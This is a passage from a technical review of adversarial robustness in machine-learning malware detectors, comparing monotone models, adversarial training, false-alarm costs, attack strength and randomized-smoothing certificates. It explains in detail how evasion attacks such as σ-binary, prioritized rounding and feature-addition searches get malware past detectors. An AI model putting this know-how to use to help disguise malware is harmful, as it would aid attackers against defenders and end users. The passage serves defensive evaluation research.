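If a benign app has every feature of some malicious app, plus others, a monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high as the malicious one. It therefore either flags the benign app or misses the malware. Program B and the malware in the linear example are such a pair.

This limit applies to every detector that resists unlimited additions, however the defender trained it. If the attacker adds features 3 and 4 to the malware, its feature vector becomes identical to program B's, so the detector must give both programs the same verdict.

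More detailed features can separate such pairs. Herzog and colleagues report that the problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000, and 3% when it reads every feature string. If a malicious app requests only common permissions, many benign apps may request all of them too, but the malicious app's full list of features probably includes a component name or network address that those apps lack.

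The detector still has to learn that this distinguishing feature is suspicious. If the only sign of malice is a missing feature, such as the settings screen that most legitimate apps have, a monotone detector can't use that sign unless the defender reverses the feature, as Incer and colleagues did with signatures. Reversing a feature is safe only when attackers can't add it, and a settings screen is easy to add.

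Signatures aren't completely safe either. Microsoft wrote in 2019 that several malware families, including the LockerGoga ransomware, carried valid signatures, and that attackers often impersonated legitimate companies to obtain certificates. Microsoft's monotone detectors ignore signatures for this reason. Incer and colleagues reduced the risk by trusting only signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malware in the training data, and by checking the list by hand.

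### How the two approaches compare in tests

Herzog and colleagues don't compare monotone detectors with min-max adversarial training. They tested twelve existing detectors, some designed to resist evasion, but they don't describe any as trained on attacks generated against the detector as it changed during training.

The closest comparison comes from another experiment, in which the detectors could learn from attacked apps. Starting in January 2022, APG altered every malicious app, and the altered apps replaced the originals in the monthly updates. A detector could therefore receive correct labels for malware that had just evaded it. The detectors were retrained repeatedly, with a new attack on each updated model.

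Retraining helped some detectors a lot. Evasion fell from 100% to 55.4% for the Grosse-type network and from 100% to 26.0% for DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning. For the unconstrained version of MalSets, it fell from 96.5% to 24.5%. That version had an F1 score of 36.7%, close to the 38.4% of MalSets itself. Retraining did not help the ordinary linear detector, and APG's evasion rate against it remained 100%.

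But the attacker in this experiment stopped as soon as an app passed as benign, which left the app near the decision boundary, where the detector was uncertain and likely to request a label. In a second version, the attacker kept adding features until the detector was confident enough not to request one. Retraining depends on the defender noticing the attacks, while a monotone constraint doesn't. In this version, the F1 score of the unconstrained network fell to 30.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

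Gimenez and colleagues compared monotone models with what they call adversarial training, which was closer to retraining because it used a fixed set of 1,033 altered samples. Their Windows detectors used EMBER features, which include byte frequencies and other values that additions can lower. They ran eight black-box attacks on 200 detected malware samples, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. They measured detection by ROC AUC, the chance that a random malware sample scores higher than a random benign program.

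| Detector | ROC AUC | Resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees, all features | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees, all features | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees, selected features | 86.7% | 100% |
| Ordinary random forest, selected features | 95.2% | 100% |

The selected features are those that none of the example attacks had lowered. On the full feature set, the monotone constraint reduced accuracy without improving resistance, because its guarantee fails if additions can lower a feature. Retraining made ordinary models resist about 95% of the attacks with no loss of accuracy. This looks like a better tradeoff than the monotone trees offer, but the retraining samples and the test attacks came from the same toolkit. The ordinary forest's 100% resistance was also measured against eight short attacks, and a longer or better-informed search could still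 succeed.

On binary import features in the 2019 contest, the monotone network NNNN tied for first place with the GRAMS-trained network but raised about twice as many false alarms.

A defender who expects heavy padding has good reason to choose a monotone detector. Its protection doesn't depend on finding the right attack during training, and a new method of searching for attacks can't defeat it. But the guarantee covers only malware that the detector catches before padding, and it doesn't cover attacks that remove features.

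Adversarial training makes more sense when additions are difficult or limited, because the detector can still use benign evidence that an attacker can't fake enough of. Its search for attacks can also include removing features. But it can cause false alarms too. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites earlier work in which retraining on altered malware drastically raised the false positive rate.

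### Combining a monotone detector with an ordinary one

Defenders can use both kinds of detector. Incer and colleagues flagged a file whenever either their monotone trees or their ordinary trees did. To keep the total false positive rate near 1%, they set each detector to flag fewer files than it would have alone. These are the average detection rates over the five dates. The last column assumes that attackers can add features to hide all the malware that only the ordinary trees catch.

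| Detector | Unaltered malware caught | Guaranteed under additions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trees | 74.6% | 0% |
| Monotone trees | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Both combined | 75.2% | 56.0% |

The combination gives up about 6 points of guaranteed detection and gains 13 points on unaltered malware. Without an attack, it does as well as the ordinary trees. The researchers didn't test it against attacks, but the guarantee follows from the monotone part, whose score can't fall when an attacker adds features.

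An adversarially trained detector could replace the ordinary one. It might catch some of the altered malware that the monotone part misses, while the monotone part would set a minimum that doesn't depend on how well the training search works. Incer and colleagues didn't test this version.

Microsoft uses a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus. It deployed its first monotone models in late 2018 and runs them alongside ordinary ones, with another model combining their outputs. The company says the monotone models detect less malware overall but catch some that the others miss because attackers have added benign features to it. By its own count, one monotone model was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

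## What does robust training cost in accuracy and false alarms?

Neural detectors trained against added features usually lose no more than three percentage points of accuracy, but they often flag many more benign programs. In one experiment below, the false positive rate quadrupled. Part of this rise may only mean that the trained network flags programs more readily. A defender can undo that part by raising the detection threshold, but this makes the detector somewhat easier to evade.

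### Clean results of the Windows experiment

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also tested their six Windows networks on unaltered files, half of them malicious. The table gives the results, with the change from ordinary training in brackets.

| Training method | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| dFGSM | 92.0% (+0.1) | 9.6% (+1.4) | 6.4% (−1.7) |
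| rFGSM | 91.3% (−0.6) | 11.8% (+3.6) | 5.7% (−2.4) |
| BGA | 92.1% (+0.2) | 8.2% (0.0) | 7.6% (−0.5) |
| BCA | 91.6% (−0.3) | 9.1% (+0.9) | 7.6% (−0.5) |
| Grosse attack | 90.8% (−1.1) | 4.3% (−3.9) | 14.0% (+5.9) |

With the four inner maximizers, the network missed less malware but mostly raised more false alarms. According to the researchers, the search moves malware towards the feature vectors of benign programs, so the network learns to call that region malicious even though some benign programs lie in it. The same training makes the network more confident about malware where the original data contained little of it, so it misses fewer unaltered malware samples.

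Training with the Grosse attack had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that this attack raises only the network's benign output, not lowering the malicious one, so the network may not have low confidence that the altered malware is malicious. This explanation doesn't fit the network they describe, in which raising one output always lowers the other. This network may have ended up with a different balance between the two errors, but that is hard to tell with only one network per method.

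Training with BGA doesn't appear to reduce accuracy or raise false alarms. The share of malware missed fell by 0.5 points, a difference of only 19 files that could be chance. But the BGA-trained network was much easier to evade than the rFGSM-trained one.

### Near-equal accuracy can hide a large cost

Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points with rFGSM because half the test files were malware, so the extra detections offset most of the extra false alarms. Malware is usually much rarer. Here are the same error rates applied to 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious:

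| | Ordinary | rFGSM | Grosse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 812 | 1,168 | 426 |
| Malware caught | 92 | 94 | 86 |
| Precision | 10.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| Accuracy | 91.8% | 88.3% | 95.6% |

The rFGSM-trained network detects about two more malicious files than the ordinary one and raises 356 more false alarms. The network trained with the Grosse attack, which was the least accurate on the balanced test set, is now the most accurate. None of the three would be usable here at its default threshold, because more than four out of five alarms are false.

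### Later results on Android

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi reported a similar pattern in *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*. They randomly split 23,196 Malscan apps, about half malicious. The contest data that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used are more realistic, with nine benign apps for every malicious one in the training set and newer apps in the test set. In the table, k is the number of features the training search could change.

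| Test | Detector | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malscan, balanced | Ordinary network | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| | Trained with rFGSM | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| | Trained on a mixture of attacks | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| | PAD | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Contest, newer apps | Ordinary network | 0.4% | 24.6% |
| | Adversarially trained, k = 75 | 1.1% | 18.6% |
| | Adversarially trained, k = 100 | 1.6% | 15.8% |

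On Malscan, robust training lowered accuracy from 97.4% to between 94.4% and 96.2% and doubled or tripled false alarms. PAD's false alarm figure counts every "not sure" verdict as an alarm. If someone examines those apps instead, PAD's false alarm rate on the rest is 7.9%, but 4.6% of all apps need examining.

A detector can raise many false alarms and still be easy to evade. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also paired an ordinary detector with PAD's type of alteration detector, without adversarial training. The combination flagged 10.6% of benign apps, yet an attack that changed at most ten features still succeeded about 95% of the time. The same attack succeeded 36% of the time against PAD.

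In a test by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, adversarial training raised the number of flagged benign apps from 19 out of 5,000 to 53 with k = 75 and 78 with k = 100, although they write that it doesn't harm performance on clean data. The contest allowed 50, so neither network would have qualified without a higher threshold.

F1 can also hide the increase in false alarms when malware is common. If one app in ten were malicious, the k = 100 network would score 85.0%, slightly above the ordinary network's 84.4%, because it catches more malware. If one app in a hundred were malicious, it would score 49.7%, compared with 70.8% for the ordinary network.

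In tests by Bostani and colleagues, neural networks using Drebin features kept or slightly improved their F1 scores after adversarial training. But only about 10% of the apps were malware, so false alarms could have increased greatly without lowering the F1 score if better detection offset them.

### Tests on newer apps

A random split puts apps from the same years in both the training and the test data, which makes detection easier. In *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of how Android malware changes over time, four types of ordinary detector did well on apps from the training period, but their F1 scores fell sharply on newer apps, some from as late as 2025. A threshold that gives 1% false positives on old apps may therefore give a different rate on new ones.

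Adversarial training doesn't seem to make this decline much worse, but the evidence is limited. The contest's third track summarised F1 scores over four test sets from 2020 to 2022. The original Drebin classifier scored 79.3% and DeepTrust 78.2%. They differ in much more than adversarial training, so the gap of about one point doesn't show how much adversarial training lowers the score.

Bostani and colleagues describe their data as chronologically ordered, but they chose their datasets and splits to limit the difference between training and test apps. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how the detectors would perform on apps from later years.

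*REPLICANT* (2026) studies drift and evasion together, using time-ordered data with about 10% malware. It proposes a robust form of active learning, in which the defender keeps labelling a few new apps and updating the detector. According to the paper, this version performs as well over time as ordinary active learning and is as robust as adversarial training.

### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

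Lowering a detector's threshold makes it catch more malware, altered or not, but also flag more benign programs. A network that flags more programs overall can therefore look more robust without being better at telling malware from benign programs.

Suppose an ordinary detector flags 1% of benign programs and 20% of altered malware, while an adversarially trained one flags 3% and 60%. The apparent gain is 40 percentage points. If the defender raises the second detector's threshold until it also flags 1% of benign programs, it might catch only 45% of the altered malware, which reduces the gain to 25 points. The defender has to rerun the attack at the new threshold to measure this, because a higher threshold makes evasion easier.

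In the Windows experiment, the rFGSM-trained network missed 35.0% of malware under the Grosse attack and flagged 11.8% of benign files. If it had been held to the ordinary network's false alarm rate of 8.2%, it would probably have missed more malware. The published rates don't show how much more, because that depends on the scores of individual files. But the ordinary network missed 99.7% of malware under the attack, so the gain from robust training is unlikely to disappear.

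The clean results suggest that the threshold explains much of the difference in false alarms. Here are four of the Windows networks in order of their false positive rates:

| Training method | False positive rate | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse attack | 4.3% | 86.0% |
| Ordinary | 8.2% | 91.9% |
| dFGSM | 9.6% | 93.6% |
| rFGSM | 11.8% | 94.3% |

Each additional point of false positives brings fewer extra detections than the last, from about 1.5 points at first to 0.3 at the end. Gradually lowering a single detector's threshold would typically produce the same pattern. The Malscan and contest results also follow it, apart from a negligible difference between PAD and mixture training. The networks in each experiment may therefore be about equally good at recognising unaltered malware and differ mainly in how readily they flag a program. Testing each ordinary network at several thresholds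 would show whether this is right.

For a fairer comparison, *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings* (2021) evaluates two kinds of adversarial training at similar clean accuracy. One alters the classifier's internal representation of a program, and the other turns those alterations back into text strings. Training on the altered representations lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 91.8%. Training on strings generally gave more robustness at the same accuracy. But detectors with the same accuracy can have very different false positive rates, as the Windows networks did.

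Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues penalized false positives when searching for training settings. They multiplied each network's average detection rate, with and without attacks, by a factor that falls from 1 when there are no false positives to 0 when the rate reaches 5%. A network that flagged 3% of benign apps kept 40% of its score.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

Some of it is, because a detector must give the same verdict to a benign program and to altered malware with an identical feature vector. Suppose that during training a network sees a particular vector a times as altered malware and b times as a benign program. Its loss on that vector is lowest when it gives a malware probability of

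a / (a + b).

With three altered malware samples and two benign ones, the best estimate of the probability of malware is 60%, and the network flags the benign programs as well. If the training data had nine times as many benign programs, there would be 18 for every three altered samples, the best estimate would be 14%, and the network would miss the altered malware. The overlap makes one of these errors unavoidable, and the mix of training data determines which one occurs.

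The defender can also shift the balance between false alarms and missed malware by giving malware more weight in the loss. In DeepTrust's final networks, each malicious app counted 8.5 times as much as a benign one, which nearly offset the nine-to-one ratio of benign to malicious apps in the data. A lower weight would probably have led to fewer false alarms but more missed malware.

Altered malware vectors that exactly match benign ones probably explain little of the increase in false positives in the Windows experiment. A search that switches on thousands of imports will rarely produce the vector of a real program. BGA training used the same data and network design and left the false positive rate unchanged, so the data alone didn't make the increase unavoidable. Counting how many altered vectors matched benign ones would give a firmer answer.

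In Bostani and colleagues' results on the 379 RAMDA features, the effect of robust training on accuracy depends heavily on the classifier and on the altered malware used in training. The table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps.

| Classifier | Ordinary | Trained with PGD | Trained with JSMA | Trained with PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Decision tree | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
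| Linear | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |

The linear classifier lost almost 20 points with PGD, while the neural network lost about one. A linear classifier has only one weight per feature, so an adjustment that catches altered malware affects every program with that feature. A neural network can instead adjust its output for particular combinations of features.

PK-Greedy, which respects the constraints of real apps, did much less damage than the two searches that ignore them. The researchers suggest that impossible alterations create artificial overlaps between malware and benign apps, and that the classifier loses accuracy on real apps by adjusting to these overlaps.

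Training on realistic alterations may also preserve accuracy because it barely changes the classifier. On Drebin features, training the linear classifier with EvadeDroid raised robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by only 0.5%. But that explanation doesn't fit the result on RAMDA features, where the same method raised robust accuracy by 31.7% and left the F1 score almost unchanged at 71.2%.

The network's design also matters. Some of Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues' networks caught less than half of the unaltered malware when the search could change 75 or 100 features and training reused each batch ten times. DeepTrust's strong network caught 80.2% with the same reuse, but it had a different design and was trained on smoothed labels.

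### Computing time

Ordinary training needs one gradient pass through the network per weight update. A search with k steps adds at most k passes, which must run one after another because each step starts from the previous step's result. The Windows experiment used 50 steps, so each update took at most 51 passes.

Total computation grows by less than this because the search alters only malware. The Windows training set had 22,800 files, half of them malicious, and the networks went through it 150 times. Ordinary training therefore computes about 3.4 million gradients, one for each file on each pass. The search adds about 85.5 million, making the total roughly 26 times as large. Training could still take closer to 51 times as long, because a graphics processor may need almost as much time to process the eight malicious files in a batch as all 16.

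Bostani and colleagues took 4 to 140 hours to train each model on a server with an 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 processor. They estimate that testing every combination of their settings would require nearly 27,000 models. PK-Greedy can take 15 hours per pass, and at that rate ten passes would take more than six days. "Free" adversarial training avoids much of the extra work by reusing gradients.

Once trained, a robust network checks a file as quickly as an ordinary one of the same size. But a defender who retrains every month to keep up with new apps has to run the search again each time.

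## How strong were the attacks behind the robustness claims?

Many of the attacks were too weak to show that a detector is hard to evade. PAD, which combines a malware detector with an alteration detector, kept evasion below 17% against 15 gradient-based attacks, but in 2025 a new attack evaded it 94.6% of the time. An attack can be too weak because it adds few features, searches briefly or badly, or targets only part of the defence.

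### Feature budgets and search budgets

The feature budget limits how many features an attacker may add, and the search budget limits the effort spent choosing them, such as the number of steps, restarts or queries to the detector. Each addition may take work and make the program look stranger, while an attacker with a copy of the detector can search for as long as they like. A defender can therefore justify a small feature budget more easily than a small search budget.

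An attacker who can add only 20 features still has far too many combinations to check. If a program lacks 22,761 features, the number in the Windows import list, there are about 6 × 10⁶⁸ ways to choose 20 of them. A computer that tested a billion combinations per second would get through about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Gradients guide the search towards promising combinations, but it still tests only a tiny fraction of the total, so a failed search doesn't prove that a detector is robust.

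The main studies set these budgets very differently:

| Study | Feature budget | Search budget | What the attack uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2016 | 20 additions to the manifest | One feature per step, stopping at the first evasion | Weights |
| Hu and Tan, 2017 | None stated, 160 features in all | About 40 passes through the data to train the generator | Verdicts |
| Al-Dujaili and colleagues, 2018 | None | 50 steps from one starting point | Weights |
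| Verwer and colleagues, local tests for the 2019 contest | None published | Until no flip helps, with ten restarts | Weights |
| Li and Li, 2020 | Averages of 4.5 to 2,773 changes, depending on the search | Up to ten times the training steps, in up to five rounds | Weights |
| Li and colleagues (PAD), 2023 | None | 500 steps for PGD-ℓ1, 100 for the stepwise mixture | Weights of both networks |
| Android contest, 2025 | 25, 50 or 100 changes, including some removals | A genetic algorithm | Scores |
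| Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025 | At most ten additions | Ten attempts | Nothing from the target |
| Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025 | 10, 50 or unlimited changes | 10,000 steps, repeated for some defences | Weights of the whole system |
| Herzog and colleagues, 2026 | 100 code fragments | From random picks to ranking every useful fragment | From verdicts alone to weights |

In the last study, evasion depended heavily on the search method and the attacker's knowledge, even with the same feature budget. Averaged over the non-monotone detectors, evasion was 62.3% for blind random picks and 96.4% for the attack that used the detector's weights. But a more elaborate search isn't always stronger. AdvDroidZero, which uses the detector's responses to guide its choices, averaged 61.3%, while random picks from a pool of useful fragments averaged 82.8%.

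### What 50 steps can cover

Al-Dujaili and colleagues gave each of their attacks 50 steps, but a step means something different in each method:

| Method | Most features it can add | Altered vectors whose loss it compares |
|---|---|---|
| BCA | 50 | Up to 50 |
| BGA | Thousands | Up to 50 |
| dFGSM and rFGSM | Thousands | 1 |

BCA can add at most 50 features, but the GRAMS team reported needing hundreds of changes to reach a peak in the loss. The gradient-sign methods can add many more, but they round to binary values only once, at the end, so each run tries only one altered vector.

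An attack's strength also depends on its step size. With steps of 0.02, dFGSM has to raise a feature at least 26 times before its value passes 0.5 and rounds to 1. A search shortened to 20 steps would return every sample unchanged, so any detector would appear completely resistant to dFGSM.

Giving two attacks the same number of steps doesn't make them equally strong. A better comparison would also count how often each attack runs the detector and let each search continue until more steps stop helping.

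### A sparse attack for binary features

In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed σ-binary, a sparse attack on Android detectors that searches for a small set of changes. It requires full knowledge of the detector and minimises the sum of two quantities.

One is the network's malicious output minus its benign output, before softmax turns them into probabilities. This falls as the app comes closer to passing as benign. The other is a smooth estimate of how many features have changed. If δ is the change to a feature, that feature contributes

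δ² / (δ² + σ).

With σ = 0.01, for example, a full change of 1 contributes 0.99, and a change of 0.1 contributes 0.5. Ten changes of 0.1 therefore contribute about five times as much as one full change, which pushes the search towards a few large changes.

The attack also erases changes below a cut-off. It raises the cut-off to find a smaller set of changes while the app evades detection, and lowers it when the app is detected. After each step it rounds the result to 0s and 1s and keeps the successful version with the fewest changes. If the defence includes an alteration detector, the attack adds a penalty for triggering it.

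### Why one evasion rate is not enough

σ-binary records the fewest changes it found for each app, so one set of runs gives the evasion rate at every feature budget. For example, if it needs 2, 4, 4 and 15 changes for four apps and fails on a fifth, the evasion rate is 20% with a budget of 3, 60% with a budget of 5, and 80% with a budget of 20.

These are the results on the Malscan apps. "Mixture" means training on the worst of several PGD searches, and an app evades PAD only if it passes both of PAD's networks.

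| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Median changes when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| rFGSM | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 |
| Mixture | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 |
| PAD | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 |

Adversarial training made evasion harder, raising the median number of changes needed from 4 to as many as 30, but it didn't stop an attacker who could make unlimited changes. Which defence is better also depends on how many changes the attacker can make, so an evasion rate at a single limit isn't enough to compare them. The mixture-trained network was clearly better than PAD at 10 and 50 changes, while PAD was slightly better with no limit.

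The figures don't strictly measure addition-only attacks, because the published rounding procedure can also switch features off. An attacker who can only add features might need more changes or fail more often. The paper also doesn't explain why it lists 3,104 malicious test apps, when a fifth of its 11,583 malicious apps would be about 2,317.

### How a search can miss working attacks

A test that reuses the training attack mostly shows that training worked against that attack. GRAMS made the problem plain in 2019, when it evaded an rFGSM-trained network about eight times as often as rFGSM did. But even a familiar attack can become much stronger with more steps, better rounding and settings tuned to the target. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi reran several older attacks in this way, with no limit on changes:

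| Attack | rFGSM-trained | Mixture-trained | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ1 | 80.0% | 32.8% | 69.1% |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 89.2% | 91.8% | 79.9% |
| Mimicry | 83.9% | 83.1% | 67.2% |
| σ-binary | 99.5% | 96.6% | 94.6% |

PAD had resisted PGD-ℓ1 and PGD-ℓ2 in its original tests, so much of the increase from under 17% didn't require a new kind of attack. Some of the increase may come from differences between the two trained copies of PAD or between the changes that each study allowed.

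Mimicry, which doesn't use the network's weights, evaded the mixture-trained network 83.1% of the time, while PGD-ℓ1, which does use them, evaded it 32.8% of the time. An attacker who knows the weights can always do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the lower figure reflects a poor search by PGD-ℓ1. AME-AT, whose weights had helped the organisers' attacks so little in the 2019 contest, showed the same pattern.

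Gradients too small to guide the search are one possible cause. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the network's probability for "malicious". If the malicious output exceeds the benign output by 20, this factor is about 0.000000002. σ-binary avoids this problem by using the difference between the two outputs directly.

Rounding can also undo a successful attack. Suppose an attack turns [1,0,0,0] into [1, 0.45, 0.3, 0.1], which the network classifies as benign. Rounding at 0.5 gives back the original malware. The "prioritized" rounding in σ-binary instead sets features to 1 one at a time, starting with the largest change, and runs the detector after each one. It tries [1,1,0,0], then [1,1,1,0], and stops as soon as the detector classifies the app as benign.

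The researchers tested this with an older image attack by Carlini and Wagner, which tends to make many small changes. Against the undefended network, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with prioritized rounding and 49.5% with the better of two common rounding methods. Against PAD, the success rates were 36.8% and 8.3%. A defender using the common methods would have credited PAD with resistance that came from the rounding.

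Too few restarts cause a similar error. If one run of a randomised search has a 10% chance of finding a way past the detector, ten independent runs have a chance of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Restarting an attack helps less if every run begins at the same point and follows nearly the same path, so GRAMS used starting points that resembled benign samples.

### Attacks on the wrong target

Some tests generate altered malware against one model and then run it through another. This fairly simulates an attacker who can't see the detector, but it provides little evidence about the worst case. An attack designed against an undefended substitute may add a home-screen widget even though the defended detector has learned to ignore widgets. Verwer and colleagues found that evasion fell significantly even when the attacker knew the type of defence but lacked the exact network.

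An attack can also target only part of a defence. When σ-binary targeted only PAD's malware detector, it fooled that detector on every app, but PAD's alteration detector flagged all but 3.3% of the altered apps. When the attack targeted both networks, 94.6% evaded the whole system. For another defence, DNN+, which adds an extra class for altered samples, the evasion rate rose from 61.4% to 100%.

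### Vectors that no program would have

The errors above make a detector look safer than it is. Editing feature vectors directly can have the opposite effect, because the altered vector may not match any working program.

Herzog and colleagues harvested 33,280 code fragments from benign apps. Many had identical effects on the detector's 10,000 features, leaving 3,143 distinct changes. An attacker limited to these changes has far fewer options than one who can switch on any feature separately, though the number of combinations is still enormous. Attacks built from these fragments are closer to real ones than free edits to the features are, but the researchers calculated the fragments' effects in advance instead of building every altered app, so the results don't test finished malware.

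Attacks on feature vectors are still useful for finding weaknesses. If a search could cover every possible addition and found none that evaded the detector, real addition-only attacks would fail too. A high evasion rate on vectors is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how many of the successful alterations an attacker could make in real malware.

### Exact search

An exact search finds the worst case within a budget of k additions. This is easy for a linear detector, because the worst additions are the k absent features with the most negative weights. In a neural network, the effects of additions depend on each other, so the worst pair may not include the worst single addition.

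When the attacker's budget is very small, a defender can check every possible combination of added features. A malware sample with 22,761 absent features allows 22,761 single additions, about 259 million pairs and about 2 trillion triples. For a network like the one in the Windows experiment, checking all the pairs for one sample takes roughly 5 × 10¹³ multiplications, which is manageable on a modern graphics processor. Checking all the triples would take more than 7,000 times as long.

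On small networks, branch-and-bound methods can either find an evading vector or prove that none exists. They calculate a lower bound on the scores of a group of vectors. If the bound is above the threshold, they discard the group. Otherwise, they split it and repeat. The number of groups can grow exponentially.

Exact results on a small network can also show how good a search is. If the true worst-case evasion rate is 40% and the search finds 39%, it misses very little on that network, but if it finds only 15%, its results on larger networks deserve little trust.

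### Certificates from random noise

A certificate proves that no alteration within a stated budget can change the verdict. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) develops one for binary vectors using randomized smoothing. The smoothed detector makes many noisy copies of a feature vector, runs an ordinary detector on each copy, and returns the majority verdict. In each copy, every absent feature switches on with probability p₊ and every present feature switches off with probability p₋.

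The simplest case has no random additions, so p₊ = 0. Let p₋ = 0.8, and suppose the detector flags 90% of the noisy copies of a malware sample. If an attacker adds two features, the noise deletes both of them in 0.8² = 64% of copies. Those copies look exactly like noisy copies of the original malware, so the detector flags 90% of them. That guarantees a malicious verdict on at least

0.64 × 0.9 = 57.6%

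of all copies. This is a majority, so no choice of two additions can hide the sample. With three additions, the guaranteed share is 46.1%, and the certificate fails. The sample may still be safe, but this argument can't prove it.

Random additions strengthen the guarantee. When p₊ = 0, a copy that still contains an added feature could never have come from the original malware, so the certificate has to assume that the detector calls it benign. With p₊ = 0.01, such copies sometimes do come from the original. Here is how often one added feature appears in the copies:

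| Feature in the noisy copy | Copies of the original | Copies after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 99% | 80% |
| Present | 1% | 20% |

Suppose again that the detector flags 90% of the original's copies. The certificate doesn't look inside the detector, so it considers the least favourable one that fits this figure. That detector flags only copies without the feature, since those become rarer after the addition. It flags 90/99 of them, which leaves

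0.80 × 90/99 ≈ 72.7%

after the addition, still a majority. For r additions, the certificate sorts the copies into r + 1 groups by how many of the added features they contain. It fills the groups in order, starting with the one that the addition makes rarest relative to the original. The number of groups doesn't depend on the length of the feature list, which keeps the calculation fast.

The following table gives the share of the original's noisy copies that the detector must flag before the certificate holds, with p₋ = 0.8:

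| Additions | p₊ = 0 | p₊ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 61.9% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| 4 | Impossible | 96.9% |
| 5 | Impossible | 97.1% |

### The sizes certified in practice

Bojchevski and colleagues tested the method on graphs and images. In one experiment, a neural network classified the nodes of a citation graph, each with a list of binary attributes. These are the largest numbers of changes they could certify, averaged over the nodes:

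| p₊ | p₋ | Additions only | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 3.38 | 9.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 4.94 | 12.65 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.14 | 18.66 |

Separate probabilities raised the number of certified additions from 2.03 to 4.94, but attackers of malware detectors are usually allowed 20 to 100. The certificate also has a small chance of error because the researchers estimated the majority from a million noisy copies per node, at a confidence level of 99%.

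The method would be harder to use with Drebin features. There are about 545,000 of them, so adding each absent feature with probability p₊ = 0.01 would add about 5,450 random features to an average malicious app, which has only 62. A defender would need a much smaller p₊, which brings back the limit of about three additions when the deletion probability p₋ is 0.8. Raising p₋ to 0.99 would raise that limit to 68 in theory, but the noise would then delete all 62 original features in more than half of the copies. In that case, the detector could flag the malware only by also flagging an empty feature vector.

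Later work offers more flexible noise. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses the same two flip probabilities in the lower level of a two-level scheme and keeps separate limits for additions and deletions. A malware defender might want different probabilities for manifest entries and code features, since one may be easier to add than the other. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) points out that the computation required for the 2020 certificate grows exponentially with the number of distinct probabilities, and instead uses another certificate with a closed formula.

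A monotone detector gives a stronger guarantee than smoothing against unlimited additions, and it needs no sampling. Smoothing is more useful when the attacker can make only a few changes or when the defender also wants a guarantee against deletions.

### What a convincing test would report

A convincing test would give the evasion rate at several limits on the number of added features, from zero to the most an attacker could plausibly add, with every detector set to the same false positive rate. It would run several different searches on each malware sample, including one that doesn't use gradients, and count the sample as evading detection if any of them succeeded. It would also show how the evasion rate changes as the search gets longer, because a search is too short if doubling the number of steps and restarts still raises the rate.

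In a stronger evaluation, researchers would attack the complete defence with full knowledge of it and repeat the training with different random seeds. They would report attacks on feature vectors separately from attacks on working programs. Publishing the weights and the altered samples would let others try to improve on the result.

Attacks alone give only a lower bound on the worst-case evasion rate, but for small attack budgets, certificates or exact search can also give an upper bound. If attacks evade a smoothed detector on 30% of malware and certificates guarantee detection of 45%, the worst-case evasion rate lies between 30% and 55%, apart from sampling error.

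The σ-binary evaluation meets several of these conditions, with long searches, settings tuned to each defence and results across feature budgets. But it compared the detectors at different false positive rates (the ordinary network flagged 3.1% of benign apps and PAD flagged 10.4%), and the attack edited feature vectors instead of apps. Its high evasion rates are good evidence that the defences were weaker than earlier tests suggested. A better search could still raise the lower rates, such as 23.3% for the mixture-trained network at ten changes.

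## Can attackers only add features?

Attackers can also remove features, because malware can often keep a behaviour while hiding the feature that reveals it to a static detector. Network addresses and function calls are easier to hide than permissions, which Android enforces. In a 2025 test, common hiding techniques lowered the Drebin detector's detection rate only from 91.4% to 87.6%, but the researchers did not tailor them to evade it. Adding features has limits too, because working code that adds one feature brings others with it.

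### How a feature can disappear while the behaviour stays

In their argument about WriteFile, Hu and Tan assume that a program has to import a function to use it. But a Windows program can also look up a function while it is running, and the function then doesn't have to appear in the import list. A program can therefore write files even though the detector records a 0 for WriteFile.

Dillon (2020), in *Feature-level Malware Obfuscation in Deep Learning*, makes the same assumption for Android, presuming that malware can't ultimately hide its intents, permissions and function calls from the system. The system sees each call when the app makes it, but a static detector inspects the file before the app runs and finds only what is readable there.

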